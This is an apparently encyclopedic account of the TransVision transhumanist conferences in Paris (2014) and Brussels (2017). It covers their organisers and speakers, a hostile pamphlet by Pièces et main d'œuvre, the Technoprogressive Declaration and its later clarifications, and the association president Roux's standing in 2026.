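Since 1998, local groups have been free to use the TransVision name for two or three days of talks, to which they invite the rest of the transhumanist movement. After a reportedly chaotic edition in Milan in 2010, there was no further conference until the association held one in Paris from 20 to 22 November 2014.

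IRCAM's notice credits Roux with organising the TransVision 2014 conference, but other groups were also involved. The Kurzweil Library's *TransVision 2014* (2014), an announcement from that January, names the association as sponsor, in partnership with fiXience, which stages debates about science, and ESPCI, the Paris engineering school where the conference took place. Another group, Traces, ran the venue. Roux presided over the host association and represented it publicly during the three days, while young staff from fiXience and Traces handled the registration desk.

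The organisers chose the theme "Transhumanism and the social question". They argued that almost no international conference on transhumanism had focused mainly on social justice, and that the French often equated the American movement with extreme free-market liberalism. They also promised to listen to people who thought enhancement would worsen inequality. The theme suited Roux, who had long belonged to ATTAC, a group critical of financial globalisation. His favourite motto, "Another transhumanism is possible", adapts the slogan of the anti-globalisation movement.

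The programme went beyond the theme. Hughes mapped the political currents of transhumanism. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, spoke on cognitive enhancement, and Aubrey de Grey spoke on abolishing ageing. Natasha Vita-More, then president of Humanity+, argued the libertarian case, comparing self-improvement to putting on one's own oxygen mask first. In *Éducation et transhumanisme*, Pavie (2014) considered the role of responsible innovation in teaching. The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier spoke as a critic, and Laurent Alexandre closed one session by calling Ray Kurzweil's promises about longevity a fraud.

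Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist Party spokesperson and former member of parliament, was probably the most valuable participant the association attracted. Its leaders had failed to attract politicians to a conference in 2011. Narassiguin told them that being on the left meant treating new technologies as opportunities for human progress, and that socialists needed to debate what humanism would mean in this century.

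### The cyborg in the audience

The organisers had spent hours discussing how to keep out Pièces et main d'œuvre, whose sympathisers, dressed as apes, had disrupted a 2013 debate on synthetic biology. They checked the bookings and kept someone at the door throughout. One opponent bought a ticket, and three people handed out leaflets outside.

The result was *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, a pamphlet from February 2015. Pièces et main d'œuvre tell the story through a melancholy cyborg from the year 2211 who travels back to find out why humans gave up being human. Much of it is abuse, often about people's looks. Dorthe appears as a "contrite priest". The description of Roux is milder. He reminds the cyborg of a youth club director, someone you would trust with your children.

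The satire also contains some useful reporting. The cyborg counted 80 people in a half-empty lecture hall, only 30 to 40 of them members of the public, and perhaps half of those stayed for all three days. Many journalists came, including some from Agence France-Presse, *Libération* and the television channel France 2, and Roux could hardly believe that the free newspaper *Metronews* had put the event on its front page. Twyman (2014), a friendly witness, also noted the national media attention in *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, and praised the organisers for inviting speakers who openly opposed transhumanism.

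The two accounts differ on whether anyone listened to those critics. According to the pamphlet, Besnier's praise of life's unfinished and unpredictable character met with silence, and he served as a tolerated critic whose presence made the association look democratic. One woman, who had made fun of the protesters' leaflet that morning, said as she left in the evening that the speakers had brushed inequality aside rather quickly. If she was typical, the conference fell short on the question it had set itself, but she is only one listener, quoted by a hostile reporter.

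The pamphlet also alleges that American transhumanists paid for the event through Humanity+, the IEET and the Terasem foundation of the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. It gives no amounts and cites no document. Some outside funding is plausible, since an association that relied on 30-euro subscriptions could hardly have paid for three days with two interpreters on its own. Even if the claim is true, the funders don't seem to have dictated the programme, which was to the left of what Humanity+ usually offered.

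The pamphlet's best argument concerns choice. The organisers had screened a documentary about deaf people who refuse cochlear implants, and invited some of them to a debate. Roux concluded that transhumanists and deaf people without implants both reject the normalisation of the body and want to be free to choose. Pièces et main d'œuvre answer that nobody is free to refuse a technology once all of social life depends on it, and cite the smartphones everyone carries. Alexandre had given an even better example on stage when he predicted that parents who object to selecting embryos for intelligence would soon give in to keep their children from becoming the servants of other people's children.

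Roux's reply to the deaf speakers doesn't resolve this objection. A right to refuse does little for people who would lose their jobs or friends by refusing. Fair access doesn't help either, because it removes the price barrier but not the pressure to adopt.

### The Technoprogressive Declaration

On the Friday night of the conference, a small group met to write down what technoprogressives had in common. *Technoprogressive Declaration* (Hughes, 2014) lists those present as the members of the association, Twyman for the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood for the discussion group London Futurists, and Hughes for the IEET. Hughes had circulated a first draft beforehand. Roux was therefore right to tell his Auteuil audience that his association took an active part in adopting the Declaration, though no account identifies any sentences he wrote himself.

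Hughes's draft demanded rights for certain animals, such as great apes and dolphins. In the one known French contribution to the text, the association's leaders asked him to remove these examples because they feared that the French public would ridicule them. The final text mentions only "the expansion of rights to all persons, human or not", which is safer but rather unclear to anyone who doesn't know what was removed.

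The Declaration opens, "The world is unacceptably unequal and dangerous." Its signatories hold that human emancipation requires both technological progress and democracy. They seek alliances with movements for workers, disabled people, sexual minorities, reproductive rights, digital rights and drug law reform. They want much more public research into ageing and universal access to any resulting therapies. They also want everyone to have a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education as machines destroy jobs. They promise to work with groups trying to reduce threats to humanity's survival.

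The Declaration says technologies must be "well-regulated", but the only specific reform it proposes is to approve drugs and devices faster. That is in tension with Roux's later call for more thorough testing. Both could be achieved if the delays are mostly administrative, but the Declaration doesn't make that argument.

Eight organisations eventually signed the declaration, including the association and Twyman's institute, along with more than fifty individuals from about fifteen countries. The UK Transhumanist Party, founded in 2015, drew on the text for its politics. Academic interest was modest. Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective's *Technoprogressive Declaration* page reposts the text with two short comments by researchers in London and Moscow.

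### Brussels, 2017

Roux first had the idea of holding a second TransVision. He wanted a meeting where transhumanist groups could compare their experience of organising, rather than the usual talks on longevity or automation. The new manager of the Grand Café Muntpunt in Brussels had offered the association a venue, and the conference took place there from 9 to 11 November 2017. The first day was for reports from each country, the second for closed workshops and the third for the public.

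The press release that Roux and Cœurnelle signed after the meeting names no organiser other than the association. Wood (2017) reproduces it in English and French in *TransVision 2017*. The French version says that the meeting took place at the initiative "notably" of the association, so others may also have initiated it. Cœurnelle's longevity group, Heales, was linked to the event through him.

According to the release, transhumanists "from 20 countries and 4 continents" had united around a technoprogressive statement, but Dorthe, who attended, put the number of participants at a little over thirty. Several of the contributions came by video, and most participants already knew each other.

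Roux got at least part of the exchange he wanted. Many groups described ten or twenty people meeting in a café. A Polish speaker said that volunteers' enthusiasm "burns out after a while" without money or academic support. Mira Kwak, a designer who had paid her own way from South Korea, surprised the room when she said she was usually the only Korean at futurist events in Seoul. Wood, then secretary of Humanity+, called that organisation almost dead. His own London Futurists had 7,000 people signed up for announcements, but only 500 to 900 came regularly. Compared with these groups, Roux's association looks like one of the movement's successes.

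On Wood's initiative, the participants also recommitted themselves to the 2014 Declaration and added ten clarifications. Some soften the original, which rejected any distinction between therapy and enhancement. The participants now rejected only a "hard" distinction, and they added that hard work can be good for people even if nobody should have to toil. Other clarifications add missing demands for a free press, independent courts and leaders whom voters can remove. In the last, the participants declared themselves ready to extend the rights of personhood to non-human animals and synthetic beings that technology has made more conscious. The French leaders, who were hosting the conference, had asked three years earlier for a similar idea about apes and dolphins to be removed.

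The participants also asked the World Health Organization to include longevity in its programme for 2019 to 2023 and presented a transhumanist costume to Manneken Pis, the Brussels fountain statue.

### Roux's position in 2026

Roux was probably still president of the association in mid-2026. In June, Speakers Academy was still offering him for conferences as co-founder and president, and in August the IEET still listed him as the association's chair. Neither entry shows when it was last checked, and the association elects its leaders every spring, so either could easily be out of date. The 2023 book with Njoh Mouelle, which presents him as president, is firmer evidence but three years older.

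Roux describes his work outside the association as mostly advisory. He writes that academics, financial groups, companies, political parties and the media frequently consult him, but he doesn't name any of them. Speakers Academy offers his talks only in French.
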